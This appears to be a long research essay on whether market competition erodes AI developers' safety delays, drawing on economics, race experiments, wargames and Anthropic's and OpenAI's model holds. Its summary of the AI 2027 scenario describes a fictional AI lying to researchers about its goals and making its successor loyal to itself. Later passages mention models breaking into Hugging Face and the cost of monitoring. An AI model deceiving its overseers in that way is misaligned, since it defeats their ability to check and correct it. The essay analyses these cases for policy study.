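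Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each point of progress contributes about 0.6 of the next one, so progress would currently slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips. A three-month delay therefore sets a company back about as much as it would under exponential growth.

The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was rising. In Anthropic's account of its own work, people used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, and agents began to write entire files in 2025 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which gives a figure of roughly four times. Anthropic also says that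 the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

These numbers are hard to compare, and the productivity gains are people's own estimates. More code also doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research progress.

Spending has risen even more steeply. Willison (2026), a programmer and AI blogger, describes an OpenAI chart of what its median researcher spends on coding agents each day. The amount was close to zero in February 2026, around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the final jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a developer can use a new model to speed up its own research before any customer can buy it. A three-month test would then delay this benefit only if the developer also kept the model from its own researchers during the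 test.

However, higher spending is weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown that much faster but algorithms have improved no faster than before, each unit of effort now produces less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

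### Acceleration that stops

Even if the loop became strong enough to sustain itself, it might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model. If AI nearly eliminated the compute needed for one of them, the total would fall by nearly half and then stop falling, because the other process would still need as much as before.

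The first developer to have such a spurt would temporarily be up to twice as efficient as its rival. A safe developer three months behind would have the same spurt three months later, as in the ceiling example.

The computing power needed for experiments could also limit the acceleration. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers need as many experiments as human researchers do, having ten times as many researchers won't make progress ten times as fast. Having the most chips would then be a bigger advantage than a three-month lead in software.

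The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a program can check the results, without becoming much better at most of the work that customers pay for. A safe developer might then fall far behind in research without losing many sales. Its rival could still become dangerous if skill at research eventually carried over to other abilities, and the safe developer could not tell from its steady revenue that this was happening.

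If customers do notice the difference, another feedback loop works against the safe developer. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. A developer that loses customers because of a delay would therefore have less to spend on its next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies. They add that investors, rather than customers, still finance most of what these companies spend, which weakens the loop for now.

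In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that a system can start amplifying itself before anyone can see it speed up, so past progress may not show when such an acceleration begins. A developer deciding how long to test its next model therefore can't assume that a three-month delay will always affect its competitive position as much as it does now.

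## How quickly markets have removed costly practices in other industries

In a growth equation, the speed at which competition removes a costly practice depends on the numbers chosen. Economists have argued about the real speed since the 1950s, because much of their theory depends on it. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Few managers work that way, but the assumption does little harm if competition soon eliminates the firms that fall short of it.

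### Does competition leave only the most profitable behavior?

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, although they chose it by chance. Competition can change an industry in the same way, without changing any manager's mind. If wages rise, every employer may keep the same workforce, but those that already used less labor have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Similarly, average testing among AI developers could fall even if every developer kept its own tests, provided the ones that test least grew most.

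Alchian's condition for survival is fairly lenient. A firm only has to make some profit and outdo its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A safe developer with costs 10 percent above the minimum can therefore last indefinitely if its rivals waste 10 percent on something else.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that businesses that fall far short of maximizing profit lose resources and are unlikely to last long, so economists may treat the survivors as if they maximized profit.

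Sidney Winter replied in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that this requires more than competition. If a firm does the profitable thing by accident this year and something else next year, its growth doesn't spread the profitable behavior. Profitable firms also have to use their profits to expand, and conditions have to stay the same long enough for the expansion to matter. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) assigns the role of genes to routines, the settled ways of doing things that firms keep while results are satisfactory and reconsider when they are poor.

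A three-month safety test is a routine if a developer runs it on every model by default. If managers debate the test before each release, market selection has no stable practice to act on, and whether the test survives depends on who wins those debates.

Alchian had already accepted that changing conditions are a problem. If someone moves the gas stations to another road, travelers who were stuck there can start moving again. A firm also can't learn the best policy by experimenting, because it can't compare this year's result with last year's when everything else has changed too. In his words, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." This gives the protection argument some support that doesn't depend on how much time competition has. A very fast takeoff could keep changing what customers want, so that competition never favors one kind of product for long. It might favor loosely restricted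 chatbots for a few months and then reliable agents.

But firms in a confusing market also copy each other. Alchian expected them to imitate whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which habit caused the success. If the leading AI developer tests very little, others might copy that even if its lead came from having more chips. Imitation requires only one visible success, whereas selection through growth also requires time for the successful firm to become large. Which process is faster depends on the market. In a small town where houses rarely sell, people can learn from their neighbors faster than wealth changes hands, but in a busy financial market, wealth may change hands much faster than people learn.

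Chance makes this harder to measure. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead and the two are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. A company that has lasted a century may just have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started. With only a handful of leading AI developers, the survival or failure of one that tested carefully is very weak evidence about the effect of testing.

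### How long mistaken investors keep their money

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that selection against mistaken investors was "excessively slow" in a model of a financial market, where selection ought to be fastest because trading is continuous and doesn't require building factories. In the model, some investors have correct beliefs about how fast the economy grows and others don't. If they are otherwise identical, the mistaken investors eventually lose everything to the accurate ones.

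A textbook case shows why. Suppose two investors care only about percentage changes in their wealth and differ only in what they expect from one risky asset. The logarithm of the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the accurate one's then falls on average by

θ²/2 per year,

where θ is the size of the mistake divided by the asset's yearly volatility. If the asset really returns 6 percent a year, the mistaken investor expects 7.2 percent, and volatility is 18 percent, θ is 0.067. The investor is wrong by a fifth, but it typically takes about 310 years to halve the investor's relative wealth, because the ups and downs of the market are so much larger than the mistake.

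An investor loses ground faster when he is wrong about many assets at once. With fifty independent assets and the same mistake about each, the halving time is about six years. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) found roughly this speed in a much fuller model, where an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years. That is about 0.12 a year, close to the made-up rate of 0.1 a year used earlier for a safety cost that accumulates with calendar time.

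For AI developers, the number of decisions a handicap affects may matter as much as its size. One extra test before release is like a mistake about one asset. The disadvantage from general caution could grow much faster, because such caution affects whom a company hires, what it trains on, which customers it accepts and how often its products refuse requests.

Market selection also acts on investors' preferences. Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, study investors who have correct beliefs but feel losses more strongly than gains. They avoid stocks, so they earn lower returns than investors without this aversion, and their share of wealth shrinks. After 100 simulated years, they still have, on average, more than half of their initial share.

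These investors lose their influence on the stock market long before they lose their money. Because they don't buy the risky stock, the other investors alone determine how much extra return it has to offer. A developer that holds back its most capable systems could similarly keep most of its revenue but have little influence over how the most advanced AI is built and used. This loss could matter more than market share to anyone who wants safe developers to survive so that they can shape the technology, and a slow decline in sales wouldn't reveal it.

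Easley and Yang also found that patience can reverse the result. If the loss-averse investors are about 2 percent more patient, they save more and come to dominate the market despite their worse investments. Yan had reached a similar conclusion about mistaken investors. By the same logic, a safe developer whose backers reinvest more or wait longer for a return might outgrow a rival that spends nothing on safety. But the investors in these models have decades to benefit from saving, and a developer in a one-year takeoff would not.

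### Inefficient and badly managed companies

Customers can keep an inefficient company in business. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studies industries with separate data on each producer's quantities and prices. Most earlier research measured productivity as revenue per unit of input, which mixes efficiency with price. A bakery that gets 10 percent more bread from the same flour and labor but sells it for 10 percent less looks about average on that measure.

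Foster and colleagues found that efficient producers tend to charge less, so the earlier research had understated how much efficiency helps a producer survive. It had also understated the effect of demand. Markets select for profitability, and a producer with higher costs can be profitable if enough people want to buy from it. A safe developer with a 10 percent alignment tax could survive in the same way if its customers trust it or find it hard to leave. New plants in these industries were at least as efficient as old ones and charged less, but were still smaller, probably because building up customers takes years.

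Bad management has also persisted. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and rewarding good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But many firms with very low scores were still in business, especially where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to its eldest son.

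The survey doesn't show how long those firms would last, but an experiment in India gives a better idea of how large a handicap a firm can survive. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave textile plants free advice on basic practices such as recording defects and organizing inventory. Productivity rose 17 percent in the first year, so the plants had been operating with a handicap bigger than a 10 percent alignment tax. Tariffs limited foreign competition, and owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so even well-run firms didn't grow large enough to push out the others. This illustrates Winter's objection that profits spread a good practice only if the firms that earn them expand.

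The growth of these plants was limited by how many family members could run a factory, but a successful AI developer can raise billions of dollars and serve customers around the world with the same model. The Indian plants are therefore good evidence that a costly practice can last for years in a sheltered market, but we can't infer much from them about how long it would last among developers that can expand so easily.

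### Airline safety after deregulation

In most of these examples, the costly behavior was a mistake. Airlines are a closer comparison, because maintenance and training cost money and passengers can't easily judge them. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that airlines forced to compete on price would spend less on safety.

Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether financial pressure affects safety, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. If lower profits lead to more accidents, competition can weaken safety much sooner than it drives careful airlines out of business. The correlation alone doesn't show that low profits cause accidents, because bad management could cause both.

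The airline industry's overall accident rate had been falling for decades before deregulation, and it kept falling afterward. The government had freed prices, but the Federal Aviation Administration still set and enforced safety standards, so no airline could openly drop below them to win customers. Crashes also frighten passengers and cost the airline a great deal of money. This case suggests that companies under financial pressure may do less safety work, but that a minimum standard for everyone can keep competition from eliminating it. Without such a standard, AI developers would have to rely on customers noticing differences in safety.

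### How much does it cost to be late?

If safety work hurts a developer by delaying its product, the relevant evidence is how well companies do when a rival gets to market first, and evidence about inefficient firms isn't much help.

Early studies of this question tended to favor pioneers, partly because they surveyed companies that were still in business. Failed pioneers couldn't be surveyed, and the companies that replaced them might be remembered as the first. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used records written at the time and found that only 53 percent of pioneers survived. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that in a later study by the same researchers, the most successful companies were "early leaders", which entered on average 13 years after the pioneer. Very few of them failed, and their market share averaged almost three times the pioneers'.

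The results depend on what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copiers, but it would be the pioneer if plain-paper copying counted as a separate market. Even allowing for that, 13 years is 52 times as long as a three-month safety test, so being first is not decisive in general.

Late entrants that overtook earlier companies usually did so by offering something better. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) mentions that Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxwell House's Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee, with a better market position. Gillette overtook Star, an earlier razor brand, through continuing innovation. A developer that arrives three months late with an equally good but better-tested model has no such advantage unless customers value the testing.

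*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, suggests when it is better to enter a market later. It measures "vintage effects", the benefit that later entrants get from newer technology. Where these effects were large, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared most about quality, and better where customers cared about variety.

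AI improves so fast that its vintage effects should be very large, but whether they help a slower developer depends on when the delay occurs. A developer that starts training three months later can use newer chips and methods, while one that spends three months testing a finished model releases a model that is already three months old. Faster progress increases both the gain from the first kind of delay and the loss from the second.

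Steven Klepper studied shakeouts in the markets for products including cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. Many companies entered these markets at first, and most then disappeared even though sales kept growing. The United States had more than 200 carmakers around 1909 and fewer than ten by the early 1940s. Companies that had entered early were more likely to survive.

In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996), Klepper attributed this to larger companies' ability to spread research costs over more sales. Suppose $10 million of research would cut the cost of making a car by $10. A company that sells two million cars would save $20 million, so it does the research. A company that sells 100,000 would save only $1 million, so it doesn't, and falls further behind. The argument applies even more strongly to AI, because training a model is very expensive and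 an extra copy costs almost nothing.

Klepper's findings and those of Golder and Tellis are more compatible than they first appear. A pioneer may launch long before most people want the product, and a company that enters 13 years later may still be early for the period of mass sales. The advantage seems to come from being large when the market starts growing quickly. A three-month delay may do a company very little harm years before that growth starts, but could do much more during it.

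### A worked example of lock-in

Some markets make an early lead permanent. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) models two products that become more useful as more people adopt them. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Half naturally prefer one product and half prefer the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that getting the product they prefer is worth an extra $20,000 to customers, and that each earlier customer makes a product worth $1,000 more, perhaps because other companies build tools for it. Once either product is 20 customers ahead, its lead is worth enough to offset a customer's preference for the other. If customers settle ties in favor of the leader, everyone buys the leading product from then on.

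Until that happens, the lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a series of fair coin tosses. If a safe developer is k customers behind, its chance of ending up as the standard is

(20 − k)/40.

The chance is one half when the products are level, and zero when the rival leads by 20. Now suppose the rival launches first and gets every customer during the safe developer's three-month test:

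| New customers per month | Rival's lead after three months | Safe developer's chance of winning | Average further time until lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 42.5% | 33 years |
| 4 | 12 | 20% | 5 years |
| 7 | 21 | 0% | Already locked in |

The delay and the products are the same in every row, so the change from a slight disadvantage to certain defeat comes entirely from how fast customers arrive. This is the simplest commercial form of the harm argument, and it involves no self-improving AI or decisive strategic advantage.

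Unlike Arthur's customers, many users of AI models can change their minds, particularly businesses that reach a model through an API. Lock-in is more likely once a company has trained its staff on one developer's agents and connected those agents to its records. This kind of lock-in wouldn't develop if the takeoff were too short for companies to do that.

### Converting the speeds to AI

The table below applies the speeds from older markets to AI in two ways. The first keeps the same speed per calendar year. The second assumes that competition among AI developers is faster, so that seven weeks bring as much change as a year did in the older market. Seven weeks is the median time a model has led Epoch AI's index.

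| Process | Time it took | Loss in one year at that speed | Time if seven weeks do the work of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse investors lose up to half their wealth share | 100 years | Under 1% | 13 years |
| Mistaken investors with many assets lose almost 95% of their wealth | 25 years | 11% | 3.4 years |
| US carmakers fall from over 200 to under ten | About 32 years | At least 9% | 4.3 years |

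The first two rows come from calibrated models, and the third counts companies, not their sales. Still, none of these processes would get far in a six-month takeoff, even at the faster speed. In a ten-year takeoff at the faster speed, the mistaken investors would lose nearly everything and most of the carmakers would disappear, but the loss-averse investors would keep more than half of their original share. So the protection argument is plausible for gradual losses of money and companies. The airlines and Arthur's model support it much less, because the suspected damage to airline safety didn't require any company to disappear, and the losses in Arthur's model come from a head start.

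The comparison with AI is weak in several ways, which don't all favor the same side. The carmaking figures cover hundreds of companies, but only a few developers train the most advanced AI. Luck therefore matters more, and those few developers may have enough pricing power to keep paying for safety.

Alchian considered earned profits essential to a firm's survival, but outside funding lets an AI developer lose money for years if investors expect a large enough reward. Investors could fund a safe developer through a whole takeoff, but they could also withdraw as soon as a rival looked likely to win.

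Short product cycles give customers more opportunities to switch, which could make selection faster than assumed in the table. They also give a developer that fell behind with its last model another chance within months, which a carmaker with an outdated factory in 1910 didn't have. Which effect is larger depends on whether the safe developer is late once or every time, and whether its investors will fund the next model after a disappointing one.

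## Experiments and simulated races

Carmakers and airlines went through a shakeout or deregulation only once, so nobody can see what they would have done with less time or a bigger prize. Experimenters can run the same race with hundreds of people and change one rule at a time, but they pay the winners only a few pounds. The stakes in wargames and written scenarios are closer to those of AI, but they are imaginary. These exercises mostly show what well-informed people find plausible, which is weaker evidence than how people behave with even a little money at stake.

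### Do people give up when they fall behind?

People in laboratory patent races are slower to quit than the simplest theory of preemption predicts, in which a company that starts a day late quits at once. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a related theory by Harris and Vickers, in which competitors go through several stages and keep deciding how much to invest. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this may have had little to do with the theory, because players generally invested more the further they had gotten.

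If managers behave like Zizzo's players, a safe developer that falls three months behind will probably keep competing. Falling behind repeatedly may be worse. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. The players responded to those changes much less than the theory predicts, and even so, most versions of the race tended toward an entrenched leader. This gives the protection argument some support, because a slow takeoff with many releases resembles these races more than a fast one does. However, the entrenched leader could also be the safe developer.

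Breitmoser and colleagues found that players invested most when they were close together. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a similar experiment, players also invested most when they were tied, and followers invested least. Players invested more after benefiting from leaked knowledge in the previous round, so copying may keep followers motivated as well as help them catch up. This experiment varied the distance to the finish, but players could choose only how much to spend on research, so it can't show whether a longer race makes people more careful.

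### A race with a safe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let players choose between safety and speed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analyzed the choices of 338 people, who each played one online race against another person. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

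The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of this, depending on the group, and one who chose it a third of the time faced a third of that risk.

These rules make a little recklessness very attractive. The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe, and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

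| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 56% |

One Unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step, and even in the riskiest group it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This may be why the level of risk made so little difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found no difference. People in the 10 percent risk group chose Unsafe more often. However, the researchers recruited that group later, with a much larger share from South Africa, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

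Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. But the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high when their rival had just chosen it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, though. In their planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, which could have been chance.

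The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect wasn't statistically significant in a slightly different version. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead seemed, if anything, to make them more likely to choose Unsafe again.

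Still, the experiment shows that people will take risks within a few minutes, long before competition could have put anyone out of business. Many chose Unsafe in the first round, before their rival had done anything. They may have anticipated that the rival would do the same, or they may just have wanted the extra 1.4 units.

All the groups played under the same rule for ending the race, so the experiment could not test whether shorter races are more dangerous. This race was short by the definition in Han's earlier models, because the prize came to about 11 units per round while players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 units per round from their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend longer races for future work. With a prize of 100 and the other numbers from Han's earlier example, including a 50 percent chance per round of catching an unsafe team, the model predicts that teams will switch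 to safety when races last longer than about 23 rounds. Researchers could test this by comparing races of 10 and 50 rounds.

### A wargame with governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a wargame in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions and decides what AI research to do, and can keep either secret. The game builds toward "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Whether the finished system is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

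*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The facilitators didn't count how often companies cut safety, but they describe it as a common pattern. Companies told governments that safety was important and then gave it low priority in their own research. Those close to finishing often ignored safety until the last moment, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it.

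Some players paused development before AI reached human level, and those games often went better. Stopping seems to be much harder when the finished system is ready and a rival may be about to release its own. Companies in the game cut safety because they feared rivals would finish first, without first having to lose customers to more careless companies. A short takeoff does least to prevent this kind of competitive pressure.

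In the simulated races, a lead was less valuable than the harm argument assumes. Teams often finished on the same final turn, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common moves, and a successful theft could erase a lead near the end. A safe developer therefore couldn't count on even a comfortable lead to give it time for testing.

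However, the ties may be largely due to the length of the game's turns. Each turn covers two years, so two companies three months apart can easily finish on the same turn. The game therefore can't show how much a three-month delay hurts a company. The facilitators also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, and they hardly changed the core rules between games, so there is no set of slow games to compare with the fast ones.

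The players' behavior is also limited evidence of how real developers would act. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper, and only 17 of the 43 games have standard written records. Players also knew the game was about to end, and a bad dice roll had no effect on them outside it. A company's managers might be more willing to wait if they expected to live with the result.

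### Spending a lead on safety

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month scenario and based partly on their own wargames. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so a three-month test would use up its entire lead over the closest of them. China is also only a few months behind.

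OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could reveal its true goals. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and the company has to decide whether to carry on or go back to a weaker model. The story splits into two endings here, so OpenBrain starts both with the same lead.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to stay ahead. American and Chinese AI systems eventually make a deal that serves neither country's people, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company gives up some of its lead to work on safety. It brings in outside experts, who find that the AI is trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company then replaces that AI with less capable systems that people can understand better. The US government gives OpenBrain computing power that belonged to its lagging American rivals.

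OpenBrain can slow down partly because the government, through that transfer, has weakened its domestic competitors. Few companies could expect such help, so the slowdown ending is poor evidence that a developer could delay as long by relying only on a lead of a few months. It also isn't a separate forecast of equal weight. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that they finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

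The assumed lead may also be too large. Someone involved in the group's wargames later concluded that the real race was closer than they had realized, but still thought one company could be a couple of months ahead within a few years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, relies much less on a lead. It recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

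A ten-year transition would normally give competition far more time to weaken safe developers. To prevent this, the plan would regulate the most advanced AI development in both countries. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that lets each side take time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners. Even at this slower pace, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. A developer whose sales grew at that rate would lose little market share from a single three-month delay.

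The plan depends on both governments keeping their word for a decade, and the results of Intelligence Rising games aren't encouraging. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply. At least one usually chose to cheat, and that team usually had enough research capacity for its cheating to matter. Cheating was harder when the players had put more work into inspections, so a deal like the one in *AI 2040* would need inspections in place before either side had much to gain by breaking it.

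## What delays for safety have cost AI developers

Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times held back finished models or stopped training, and they say most of these delays were for safety. In the podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) explains that such delays should hurt a company because, every week it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over more customers, investors and the best researchers.

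If she is right, the loss should appear in a company's revenue, user numbers or model rankings, though not necessarily immediately. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales from the first day, but one that postpones training can keep selling what it has already built and falls behind only when the postponed model would have been ready.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic reportedly had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, but didn't release it. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, only users Anthropic approved could try the first Claude. The public got access with Claude 2 on July 11, 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT appeared.

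Anthropic still grew quickly after the wait. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile of the company's chief executive, puts its annualized revenue at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion that July. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus.

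Anthropic may still have lost business by waiting. At the time of the profile, most of its revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products, not from an app like ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have won the consumer market partly by being first, in which case Anthropic lost one market and then succeeded in another. But Anthropic was only about a year old in 2022 and might not have been able to serve millions of people anyway. Four years later, nobody can separate the effect of the wait from the effects of the models Anthropic has released since.

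### Four months of Mythos

The delay of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model in early 2026, is much better documented. Amodei says the company planned to release it in February and held it until June. The Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) says Anthropic needed the time to build safeguards against misuse. The main worry was that Mythos could find exploitable flaws in nearly all major software. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely.

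Anthropic made an exception to the hold in April, when it gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*).

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the hold. Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark. The size of that lead is hard to determine, and it varies widely by test in Anthropic's own results, which R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) uses. Mythos scored 77.8 percent on a difficult programming test, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 94.5 percent on a set of advanced science questions, compared with 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

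The technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's results to the scale of Epoch AI's capability index and found Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports this analysis and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted it was meaningful.

Anthropic still led after the hold. In June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the best publicly available model. This is compatible with Amodei's remark. If rivals needed five months to match Mythos, a February release would have given Anthropic five months of selling the best model, while a June release gave it one. Anthropic would have been first in June either way, so we can't tell from its rank that month what it had lost. It also had four months to improve the model before releasing it.

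Revenue doesn't show an obvious loss either. Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the second quarter of 2026, when most customers couldn't buy its best model, than in the third, after the release. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter, which puts the second at about $11.6 billion. Revenue for the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion, so the first two quarters of that period brought in about $6.6 billion together. Even if all of that had come in the first quarter of 2026, revenue would have grown by about 75 percent in the second.

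The hold may have cost Anthropic little because the company was short of computing power. R&D World argues that the shortage probably influenced the decision to limit access. Claude's website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73 percent availability), and Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from running Claude through outside agent programs. Big Technology asks whether the talk of danger was a cover story for the shortage, or mostly marketing. thezvi took Anthropic at its word, because the world's biggest technology and security firms were cooperating and a bluff would have backfired quickly.

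Anthropic may have both sincerely feared attacks and been unable to serve everyone who wanted Mythos. If so, it gave up less revenue than the number of potential customers suggests, because it couldn't have sold them much.

Withholding a model can also protect a lead, because rivals can't train their own systems on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic apparently didn't gain much this way. According to the Russian report, Amodei doesn't consider distillation a serious commercial threat and worries more that another system could acquire the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

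When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, thezvi blamed several things other than the delay. People disliked three of Anthropic's cheaper Opus models, OpenAI's new model Astra was impressive, and some observers thought demand was seasonally low. He also mentioned that Fable's customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. That rule came with the safeguards, as did filters that interrupt about 5 percent of ordinary requests. If safety work did drive customers away that quarter, its effects on the product are a more likely cause than the four-month delay.

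### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped training twice in the summer and fall of 2026. The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and early signs suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, which Rodriguez says lasted a few weeks.

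OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety. The company's president, Greg Brockman, later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

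OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. Unlike the two-week pause, this overhead continues for as long as OpenAI keeps monitoring. OpenAI can therefore do only about five sixths as much of the work it monitors as a rival that has the same chips and skips monitoring.

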